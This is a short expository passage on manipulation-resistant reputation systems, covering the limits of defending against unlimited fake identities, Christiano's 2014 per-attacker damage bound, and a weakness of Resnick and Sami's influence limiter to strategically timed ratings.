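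No useful system can protect against an unlimited number of identities, because a system that did would have to ignore every honest rater completely. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) instead guarantees a limit on the damage per malicious user when users decide whether to deal with one another. The limit holds however many users there are, but the total damage can still grow with the number of attackers.

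The influence limiter also measures only the immediate effect of a rating. An agent could submit a rating that does little harm by itself but misleads the system when combined with later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger in recommender systems than in prediction markets, because an attacker that knows the algorithm can work out in advance how its rating will affect later predictions.
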